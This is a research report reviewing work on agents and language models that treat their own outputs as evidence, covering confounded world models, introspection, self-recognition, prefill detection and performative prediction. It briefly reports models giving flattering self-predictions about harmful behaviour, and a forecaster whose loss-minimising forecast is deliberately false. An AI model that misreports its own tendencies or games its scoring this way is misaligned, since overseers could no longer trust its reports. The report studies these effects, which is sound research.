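This resembles self-delusion, but a run of wrong sums is real evidence that whoever wrote them makes mistakes, whereas a random choice of door gives no information about the prize. The models may have correctly inferred that the transcript came from an unreliable writer and then continued it in the same style. The experiment shows that the models use their apparent past output to predict what comes next, but not that they mistake it for information about the world.

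A model can recognise an error and still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes tests in which models received a wrong draft solution to the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. When the models had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without a draft, while the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better.

A model's initial reliability does not always protect it from the effect of earlier wrong answers either. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on the same problems with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.38 after two wrong answers and 0.06 after ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.73 after two, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

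### A universal prior over whole interactions

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, extends the rule to Solomonoff induction. Each hypothesis is a program p that generates a whole interaction, including both actions and observations. The learner weights the programs by

w(p | history) ∝ w(p) · Πₖ νₚ(oₖ | a₁o₁…aₖ)

where w(p) is the initial weight, larger for shorter programs, and νₚ is the probability that program p gives to each observation. Ortega calls this the intervention posterior. Taking an action leaves every weight unchanged. If two programs predict the same observations but different actions, their relative weights never change, however well one of them predicts what the learner does.

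Wyeth and Hutter's percept-only mixture has the same kind of update. Ortega's learner also uses the programs to act, drawing one according to the current weights and taking the action it generates. It has no reward to maximise.

This creates a problem because the part of each program that generates actions is never tested. Ortega's solution is to let the learner observe other people's actions in the same positions. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a doctor or the learner writes each diagnosis at a clinic. The learner treats the doctor's diagnoses as evidence, but not its own. Each of its own is judged against what the doctor would have written instead.

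The learner's total error is then limited by

Σₜ E[Dₜ] ≤ r · C, with C = −ln w(μ)

Here Dₜ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's probabilities and the doctor's at the t-th diagnosis the learner writes, which measures how far apart they are. The program μ generates everything the world writes, including the doctor's diagnoses, and w(μ) is its initial weight. The number r is an upper limit on the odds that the learner rather than the doctor writes a given diagnosis.

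The proof has two steps. First, the universal mixture's expected log loss exceeds that of the true program by at most C in total over all the text the world generates, which includes the doctor's diagnoses. Second, the coin flip does not depend on the coming diagnosis, so the cases the learner receives are no harder than those the doctor keeps. The learner's total divergence on its own cases is therefore at most r times its total divergence on the doctor's cases.

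If μ is 1,000 bits long, C is about 693. With a fair coin, r is 1, so if the doctor would always give one definite diagnosis, the learner is expected to write a different one at most about 693 times over an infinite future. If the learner writes nine diagnoses out of ten, r is 9 and the limit rises to about 6,240.

The bound compares the learner with the doctor, not with the best treatment, and Ortega states that it does not guarantee high reward or safety. It also depends on the coin, because if the doctor instead kept the cases likely to need a rare diagnosis, the learner would see an unrepresentative sample. The guarantee also fails if the learner can tell who will write before it commits to an answer, as a chat model can when labels mark each speaker's turn. A program in which the doctor diagnoses correctly and the learner writes nonsense would then fit all the evidence, and only its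 extra length would count against it.

Like AIXI, the learner needs no description of itself for any of this, because μ has to generate only the world's responses.

### Planning with a model that didn't see the bear

A world model can make the same mistake before the agent has acted. Predicting full images at every step takes a lot of computation, so some planning systems use partial models, which predict an outcome from a sequence of actions and leave out much of what the agent would observe along the way. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that this omission can distort the predicted effects of actions.

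In one example, an agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, -0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. An agent that hugged whatever it met would average 0.25.

A partial model has to predict the reward for "visit the forest, then hug" without representing the bear. Suppose that the recorded agent hugged 90% of the teddy bears and 10% of the grizzlies. The average reward in the recordings that contain a hug is

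0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85

and this is what the model learns to predict. It treats a planned hug as evidence that the bear will be friendly.

This error can lead the agent to make the wrong decision. Suppose it can also stay at home and earn 0.6. Even if it always reacts correctly to the bear, it averages only 0.5 in the forest, so staying at home is best. But an agent that plans with the partial model expects 0.85 in the forest and goes there. The estimate becomes less accurate as the recorded behaviour improves, because an agent that hugged only teddy bears would leave recordings in which every hug earned 1.

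Anything that influenced the recorded actions but is missing from the model's inputs can act as a confounder in this way, however much data the model has. Rezende and colleagues correct for it by giving the model a variable z that lies between what the agent saw and what it did. The expected result of a new policy ψ is then

P(y | do(ψ)) = Σ over z and a of P(z) · ψ(a | z) · P(y | z, a)

where y is the outcome. This is known as a backdoor adjustment.

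A convenient choice for z is the action the agent intended, which random exploration sometimes replaced. If the agent always intends the right reaction, it intends to hug half the time. The model can learn that a hug earns 1 when the agent intended it and −0.5 when the agent intended to run. The model then correctly predicts 0.25 for hugging regardless of intention and 0.5 for following the intention. This requires exploration, because without it the recordings would contain no unintended hugs.

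In tests with learned models, a full search of the possible plans kept choosing the forest with the uncorrected model and found the right answer with the corrected one. In a simplified Pac-Man game, planning with the uncorrected model earned visibly less reward. In a three-dimensional maze with food on a randomly chosen side, the corrected model correctly generated food in about half its simulated futures, while the uncorrected model overestimated the chance of food.

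### Habits that depend on the agent's own route

An agent's current position can also mislead it, because its own earlier actions put it there. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In its main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and later has to reach the goal of the same colour. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Its position then reveals which signal it saw, so the agent can forget the signal and still choose correctly.

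Now suppose that a patch of ice pushes the agent from one path to the other. An agent that relies on its position heads for the wrong goal. The general condition for policy confounding, in terms of rewards, is

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

where Φ(s) is the part of the situation s that the agent's representation keeps, and R^π is the reward when the agent follows policy π. At the green goal, an agent that arrived by its usual route is sure to earn 1. If something else put it there, it may earn 1 or lose 1.

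A preference for simplicity could contribute to this. Suau and colleagues prove that a representation never needs more variables to work along the agent's usual routes than to work everywhere, and sometimes needs fewer. A learner that drops unnecessary variables will therefore drop the signal once its behaviour has settled.

In the experiments, agents trained with PPO, a method that learns only from its current policy's behaviour, at first improved on both the normal maze and the icy one, but got worse on the ice as they settled on particular routes. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored older experience, solved both mazes when they stored 100,000 experiences but got worse on the ice when they stored 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline on the ice, though not in another environment. The training data clearly matter,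 but the experiments didn't vary the strength of any simplicity bias, and all the environments were small grids.

Later work points to the training signal as well. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely in proportion to a score. The simplest score is Q, the expected total reward after an action. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, examines the alternative of subtracting the average value of all situations that look the same to the agent, which gives the advantage A:

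A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of those lookalike cases in which the agent is really in situation s and takes action a. Q̃ is the average for the other cases. A combination of situation and action that makes up 99% of the cases has its score multiplied by 0.01, while one that makes up 1% has its score multiplied by 0.99. Rare departures from habit therefore get more weight in training.

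In three simple environments, agents trained on Q failed when they left their usual routes, while agents trained on the advantage coped. But advantages don't fully solve the problem, because PPO normally uses them and agents trained with it still formed bad habits in the 2023 experiments. Suau found that the results also depend on the batch size and how the advantages are scaled.

### Sequence models that expect to be lucky

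A related problem affects agents that are given a desired result and act by predicting which actions would accompany it. Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, is a well-known example. Its network learns from recordings to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward that eventually followed. An engineer then specifies a high reward, and the agent carries out the predicted actions.

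Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails with three actions that the recorded agent chose equally often. One always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble and never earns exactly 1. Among recordings with a reward of 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third contain the first gamble. An agent that asks for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and averages

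2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

although it could have earned 1 every time. The recordings of lost gambles are missing from the set that the agent imitates, and collecting more data leaves the proportions the same.

Ortega and colleagues call this a form of self-delusion. The agent chooses its own target, but the network treats that target as a fact about how the episode turned out, including the luck. It therefore overestimates how often gambling wins.

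Paster and colleagues prove that such an agent can reliably reach a goal only if knowing the goal would not change the probabilities of what the environment does. Their method, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups that reflect the agent's behaviour but not its luck. It labels each recording with its group's average reward, then trains the agent on those labels. The table gives the best average results, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is a standard method that estimates the value of each action.

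| Task | Conditioning on total reward | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against a random element | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The gap was large in the gambling task, which was designed to expose the fault. In the other two tasks, conditioning on total reward did better than CQL on one and worse on the other. Many popular benchmarks from that period contained little randomness, so this weakness seldom showed up in them.

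### When an agent's own action is evidence

Ortega's rule excludes the learner's actions from the evidence. Ortega compares this rule to causal decision theory. The evidential agents of Meulemans and colleagues treat their own actions as evidence, so an agent can infer from its own cooperation that a similar agent will cooperate.

If the aim is to predict what happens alongside the action, the right rule depends on how the agent's actual choices are related to the hidden fact. When the model chooses a door at random over many rounds, the prize is behind the chosen door half the time, so Ortega's rule gives the correct probability. But two identical agents in identical situations always make the same move, so an agent that doesn't learn from its own move will predict its copy's move less accurately than it could.

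The agent's behaviour can also carry information about its hardware. When the robot in the radioactive room opened the valve by mistake, that was evidence of radiation. A rule that excludes all actions from the evidence discards this information, unless the learner treats the difference between planned and actual commands as an observation.

Exclusion is right for predicting the effect of changing an action, even when the agents are identical, because changing one agent's move after both have chosen doesn't change the other's. Rezende and colleagues mention that a model of medical records could learn that leaving hospital makes patients healthier. Discharge is good evidence of health when a doctor has examined the patient, but walking out in the hope of getting better doesn't change a patient's health.

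Correct predictions don't settle what an agent should choose. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal decision theorist can accept that evidential agents earn more than causal ones and still point out that either cooperator would have gained by defecting if the other's move had stayed the same. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about which of these comparisons should guide a choice.

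The two approaches also overlap. Ortega's learner uses other people's actions as evidence about how it should act, and only excludes inference in the other direction. And in the puzzle of the doors, treating one's own actions as evidence causes no delusion if the model represents the current chooser as uninformed. Such a model gives a choice of left the same probability wherever the prize is, so the factor P(a | θ) cancels out and the probability that the prize is on the left stays at 0.5.

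Suppose the model gives equal probability to the chooser being the expert and to the chooser being uninformed. Picking left then raises the probability that left is correct to 0.7. If the doors open after each choice, the results provide evidence about which chooser it is. Five successes in ten rounds favour the uninformed chooser by about 165 to 1, and a new choice of left then raises the probability only to about 0.502.

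"Underrepresentation" is therefore a poor name for the error as a whole. The model gives its action too large a role as evidence, and in the forest and gambling examples it also gives the action too much credit for the outcome. But in each case the model leaves out something about the source of the action. It leaves out the chooser's ignorance in the door puzzle, the bear that the recorded agent saw in the forest example, and the luck behind a recorded win in the gambling example. In the door puzzle, the model lacks a self-model, because it has no place for a chooser who differs from the expert.

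A simplicity prior could make that omission last longer. "The expert makes every choice" is a shorter hypothesis than "the expert made the recorded choices, and someone who doesn't know where the prize is makes the rest". If the difference is 20 bits, it takes about 27 rounds of the model's own choices, with the results revealed, before the longer hypothesis is as probable as the shorter one. The expert's recordings contain no such rounds, so a model trained only on them has no evidence against the shorter hypothesis.

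## Do language models represent themselves as the authors of their text?

Language models start out much like a network trained only on the expert's recordings in the puzzle of the doors. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that others wrote, and nothing in that text is marked as their own. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model's outputs have no consequences at this stage, so it would gain nothing by recognising its own text or modelling what that text leads to.

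But when someone uses the model, the network draws a token from its predicted distribution, adds it to the text, and takes the result as input for its next prediction. Its tokens are now actions, and a network that doesn't represent this will process its own last sentence as it would anyone else's.

Engineers turn a pretrained network (a base model) into a chatbot by training it further, usually only on the assistant's side of conversations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the network on example replies, typically written by people or other models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the network writes its own replies and the training rewards the good ones. This stage uses on-policy data, in which the network's own tokens cause what follows.

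By the same bit counting as in the lamp example, a variable for "I wrote this" makes the model longer during pretraining without saving any bits on the data. Training on text the model itself generated (on-policy data) could make the variable save more bits than it adds. The omission hypothesis therefore suggests that base models lack a self-model and that later training may supply one.

A language model's correct answers about itself don't establish that it represents itself as the writer of its text. The model may have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about its own workings that an outsider couldn't get from reading the same text. But it may also be applying a general description of AI systems, or relying on a surface cue such as how predictable a passage is to it.

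### Recognising its own text

Some models react differently to their own text even when nobody asks who wrote it. G. and Lindsey had the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read replies to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other chat models. They measured its entropy, or uncertainty about the next token. Entropy was clearly lowest on its own replies, and lower still when the replies appeared in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on its chat version's replies as on the others.

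Llama's replies might be easier to predict, so the researchers repeated the test with five chat models as both writers and readers. Each model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Predictability explains part of this. Let H be the model's entropy before a token and S the surprise of that token, meaning minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. When a model samples its own text, S equals H on average. G. and Lindsey added single tokens with different levels of surprise and found that entropy then changed by roughly

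ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

The sensitivity a was similar in the base model and the chat model. Both become more certain about what comes next after a token that is less surprising than expected. The constant β was near zero for the base model and for the chat model reading web text, but strongly negative for the chat model in chat format, where it became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity along directions that track surprise, its entropy rose or fell accordingly. The network could show all of these effects without representing an author.

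Direct questions about authorship have given conflicting results. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews earlier tests in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct recognised its own text across several tasks, while the base version did poorly. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found them close to chance at naming which of the ten had written a passage. When asked only whether they had written it themselves, most scored below 90%, which a model could reach by always answering no if it had written one passage in ten.

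In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) examined which text the larger Llama chat model recognises as its own. When shown one of its own one-sentence news summaries, the model gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88. The probability was near zero for text by people and for famous passages, such as Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence. The model has memorised the famous passages and predicts them easily, so low surprise can't be the only cue it uses to recognise its own text.

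But the model was about as likely to claim authorship of a base model's summaries as of its own. It also denied writing some text that the same network had produced under a different persona. When the network had been instructed to write as a librarian, the ordinary assistant later claimed the text with a probability of 0.89, compared with 0.05 when the network had written as a pirate. Across 22 such personas, this probability tended to be lower when there was a larger gap between the assistant's entropy on a text and the persona's (correlation −0.81).

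The model thus recognises the assistant character that post-training shaped, not the network that produced the words. G. interprets the results the same way. This is a limited self-model, since the same weights on the same hardware produce both a pirate's summary and a librarian's.

G. also asked the model about authorship while it was playing the personas. As the pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For distinctive personas like these, the best predictor of these claims was how much less uncertain the model was as the persona than as the assistant when reading the same text. G. suggests, from this correlational evidence, that the network compares two explanations, that the persona wrote the text or that the assistant did. If so, the model would judge authorship by comparing likelihoods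 and would need no memory of writing the text.

### Detecting words that someone else inserted

Users and researchers can write part of a model's reply and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used prefilling to test whether a model consults its earlier internal states when it judges what it meant to say. Anthropic first posted the study in 2025.

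Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 typically called the word an accident. Lindsey then reran the conversation, adding a pattern representing "bread" to the network's activity while it read the original sentence. The model now called the word an accident less often and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it.

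The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words and included several controls:

- A pattern for an unrelated word tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect.
- Adding the matching pattern after the inserted word did not reduce the disavowals.
- A separate question checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the pattern had changed what it read.

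This is the best evidence here for privileged self-knowledge. The text was identical in every condition, so a reader of the transcript couldn't have predicted the change in the model's answer. The knowledge may still be shallow. Lindsey suggests that the network stores a prediction of its next word and later checks whether the actual word matches it. The check would then measure a kind of surprise, but relative to a prediction that only the network has. The check can fail, since it led the model to accept a word it had not produced.

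G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama. They asked it to "think of a food" and explain why the food was interesting, inserted "Haggis is" as the start of its reply, and asked whether someone had prefilled the reply. Across five topics, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the network's stored information about the question with what it would have stored for "Describe haggis". The probability fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four. The replacement worked even when they made it after Llama had finished its answer. The part of the replacement that changed Llama's judgement lay outside the directions that track surprise, so this judgement and the drop in entropy probably have different mechanisms.

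G. and Lindsey interpret the stored information as Llama's intention to discuss a particular topic. But replacing that information also changes what Llama can recall of the question, and "Haggis is" is a natural start to a description of haggis. Llama might only be checking whether the reply fits the question. This objection applies less to Lindsey's experiment because it also tested whether the model could still reproduce what it had read.

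*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models without altering their internal activity. The researchers used trivial choices, such as between independent and blockbuster games, and kept only those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged an unaltered reply. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning. However, warning models in advance that someone might insert text also produced more false alarms.

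Much of this ability depends on style. Anthropic's models were much better at detecting the inserted reasoning after a different model had reworded it, and detection was harder when the reasoning imitated a model's own replies. In one set of coding transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's replies. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed its answers substantially. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every attempt, including most of its own successful ones.

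Wang and colleagues also ran a test that removed differences in task and format. Fourteen models judged whether someone had replaced an assistant's turn in a fixed conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Given one original and one replaced turn, it would rate the replaced one more suspicious about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the conversations came from existing collections, so the tested models had not written the original turns either. The result shows that a model can notice a turn that doesn't fit, which a reader can do without having written any of the conversation.

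The models almost never mentioned the alteration when they were asked only to continue an altered conversation. Recognition that appears only when a model is asked for it may not affect how the model uses its earlier statements. These experiments don't test whether such recognition prevents self-delusion.

### Predicting its own behaviour

A model might also represent itself by knowing how it behaves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts they had not answered. Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would.

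The researchers then trained Llama 70B on its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself. In the reverse test, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although it had seen no questions about the change.

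Binder and colleagues suggest that the network internally computes its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then extracts the property in question. This would be privileged access, but it wouldn't require a description of the network. Because the network is predicting itself, it only has to run as usual, without the extra bits that a self-description would normally need.

The method should fail when the answer is too long to work out within a single prediction. As expected, models could not predict the sentiment of a film review or the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a user's challenge would make them change an answer. Llama scored 74.5% when predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama.

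A sceptical explanation for a model's advantage in predicting itself is that models predict similar models well, and a model is most similar to itself. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested this on 21 open models with questions about grammar and word prediction, two areas where the probabilities a model gives to text directly show what it knows. They checked whether the match between a model's answers and its own probabilities was closer than a nearly identical model would achieve. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely explained the advantage.

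Ordinary training can also produce correct self-predictions as a by-product. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer each of 500 prompts with a particular word, picked at random from a list of 50. The model then got better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question that had not appeared in training. It answered using the link it had learned between each prompt and its word.

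As Lindsey describes *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking although nobody had taught them to. Lindsey takes this to require privileged access. Later work produced the same self-description by adding a single fixed pattern to a network's activity. The pattern may represent risk in general and affect both the choices and the self-description, without the network observing its own choices.

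These reports are also fragile. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes this kind of self-awareness as unreliable unless researchers train it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* found that accurate self-reports appeared suddenly, long after a model had learned to make the decisions it was reporting on.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether self-descriptions are about the model that gives them. They measured 12 models on nine behavioural tests, including how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. Each test had many conditions, such as different school subjects. Each model predicted its own rate in each condition, and the researchers compared those predictions with several alternatives.

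| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

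Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. A model's answers fitted its own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than other models' behaviour (0.25). Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better than smaller models, although the margin of error allows for a small improvement. Asking about "you" did consistently make the predictions more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

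A test can show that a model knows something specific about itself only if models behave differently on it. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 4% of the reliable variation in the capability test was specific to each model, compared with as much as 97% in tests of agents following a policy. On the two policy tests, a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general (correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour about as well (0.24 and 0.21). Self-predictions based on the exact questions added a little information to the average of other models' behaviour, though this could come from reading the questions well.

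The results of Binder and colleagues and those of Blandfort and Pawar are compatible. A network computes its reply to a single prompt every time it reads that prompt, so training can connect a self-report to that computation. But the network does not compute, in any one conversation, how often it gives in across hundreds of them. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. This improved some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

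These models do place themselves in the world as AI assistants, but their self-model is mostly generic and leaves out what distinguishes one model from another. A preference for short descriptions could explain this, since "I behave like a typical AI assistant" is shorter than a detailed record of one model's behavior. But Blandfort and Pawar give a simpler explanation, which is that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

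### Words that the model has yet to write

A model writing a rhyming couplet can look for a rhyme when it reaches the last word, or it can choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings. At the end of the first line, the network's activity already represented "rabbit", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the ending.

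This evidence came from a few examples in one closed model. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including base and chat versions. They changed the network's activity at a single position near the end of the first line, using the average difference in activity between lines with two different rhymes. This reliably changed the rhyme of the second line. They also gave each model second lines with the last word removed and without the first line. The models completed these lines with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line already made that rhyme more likely.

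Other experiments suggest that open models plan less than this. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish between information that a network contains and information that it uses. In the largest models of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. In ordinary text, they could predict a word eight tokens ahead no better than by using word frequencies. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which still relied on the last word of the first line.

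This complicates the results of Maar and colleagues, who sometimes changed the last word's representation. Doing so may change only which word the second line has to rhyme with, not any plan for a particular ending. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a similar limit in the Qwen-3 family. Altering the rhyme representation changed the final word in the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But when an unaltered model finished a line whose middle had been written with the alteration, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The two studies can both be right if the middle words make the planned rhyme more likely, but not by enough to outweigh the first line.

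When a model does plan, it chooses some words for what they make possible later, which is a kind of action effect. But planning doesn't require a self-model. Human poets plan their rhymes, so a network that predicts their poems benefits from representing the word the poet is aiming for. The presence of planning in base models fits this explanation.

G. and Lindsey looked for a difference between predicting someone else's choice and making one. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight open requests such as "think of a food". The chat version of Llama mostly chose the same few topics, while the base version's choices varied much more. When the researchers inserted an opening about another topic, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the question had asked for that topic. The base model's entropy was lower, perhaps because the opening revealed which of many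 possible topics the writer had in mind.

A model can be more certain of the topic it will choose than of the topic an unknown writer would choose freely, so we would expect these results if the chat model treats the reply as its own. But post-training is known to make models' outputs less varied, and a network with a narrow range of answers would produce much the same results without representing itself as the one choosing.

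### Which stage of training makes the difference?

Chat models differ from base models in several ways, so comparing only the two cannot isolate the effect of on-policy training. The OLMo-3 family is more useful because its developers published the network after each training stage. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of OLMo-3 32B on its own text and on other models' text.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used OLMo-3.1-32B for a different test, introduced by Lindsey. Researchers add a pattern for a concept to the network's activity and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a pattern. None of the base models detected injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. This test concerns a model's access to its internal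 states, which is a different part of a self-model from authorship.

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower entropy on its own text | No | Only in the assistant's turn | In every format |
| Detecting an injected concept | No better than chance | No better than chance | Better than chance |

Both abilities were present before reinforcement learning, which then widened the entropy gap. SFT and DPO can both use stored replies that the model did not write, so neither ability requires on-policy data.

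*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* includes a more controlled comparison. The researchers briefly trained the SFT version of OLMo on 5,000 pairs of replies, using a different method for each model, and subtracted each model's false-alarm rate from its detection rate. The difference was 14.4 percentage points after DPO, −13.5 after further SFT on the preferred replies, and 0.6 after DPO with the preferences shuffled. Learning from the contrast between better and worse replies therefore mattered, though the contrast did not indicate who wrote them. Applying DPO directly to the base model also gave a positive difference of 8.4 points.

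The failure of base models in such tests could partly reflect how they answer questions. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought in 42.3% of the trials without one and in about 40% of those with one, so it may have been continuing a plausible dialogue. A model can also detect something and deny it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs of detection inside a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that usually answered no. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its rate of reported detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. But post-training changes more than what models report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced detection in Gemma to a circuit that it did not find in the base model. Base models also showed no effect in the entropy test, which doesn't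 involve asking the model questions.

G. and Lindsey tentatively suggest how training on stored replies could teach a network to recognise its own replies. Training on the assistant's turns makes the network more confident in them, so its own replies contain fewer surprising tokens. This lowers its entropy through a mechanism the base model already has. If so, the network learns to be confident when it reads text like its own, without needing any training signal that it is the author. They add that on-policy reinforcement learning might still produce a different kind of self-recognition. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a network on its own replies and another on equally good replies from a different model, and comparing the two.

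The pattern across base models fits the bit-counting argument. They plan rhymes, which helps them predict human poets, but they don't recognise their own text, which wouldn't help them predict anything in pretraining. A simplicity prior need not be the cause, because training doesn't favour a feature that never reduces the training error, even in a network with only a weak bias towards short descriptions.

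## Do predictors represent the effects of their own predictions?

When a language model plans a rhyme, it only has to anticipate its own text. Output influence is harder to anticipate because it works through other people. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The traffic forecast that sends drivers into the tunnel makes the jam it predicted less likely.

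In ordinary machine learning, a model minimises its expected loss on data from a fixed distribution. If people act on the model's forecasts, the distribution depends on the model. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution that results from using it, which is the distribution given do(θ). Perdomo and colleagues define two goals:

stable model: θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ loss(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

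optimal model: θ_O = argmin over θ of E[ loss(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A stable model is the best one for the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. It can differ from an optimal model, which has the lowest loss when each model's effect on the data is included.

### An accurate forecast with a higher loss

The following example is original to this report. An event has probability

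q = 0.2 + 0.5f

when the published forecast is f. Without a published forecast, the probability is 0.2.

Suppose a forecasting service first publishes a probability of 0 for an event. The event happens 20% of the time, so the service retrains and publishes 0.2. Publishing 0.2 raises the event's probability to 0.3, and the next two forecasts are 0.3 and 0.35. Each round halves the distance to 0.4, where the forecast equals the event's probability and retraining changes nothing.

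The expected squared loss of a forecast f is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = 0.2 + 0.1f

so the lowest loss comes from forecasting 0, although the event then happens 20% of the time.

| Forecaster | Published forecast | Resulting probability | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on events without published forecasts | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Retrained until the forecast is stable | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
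| Minimises loss, including the effect of its influence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The false forecast gets a better score because squared loss increases with the event's unpredictability as well as with the forecast's error. A forecast of 0.4 has no error, but the event's unpredictability, q(1 − q), adds 0.24 to the expected loss. With a forecast of 0, the error adds 0.04 and the unpredictability only 0.16, for a total of 0.20. Log loss, which language models minimise in pretraining, has a similar effect. A forecast of 0 would have infinite expected log loss, but the best forecast in this example is still too low, at about 0.18 when the event's probability is about 0.29.

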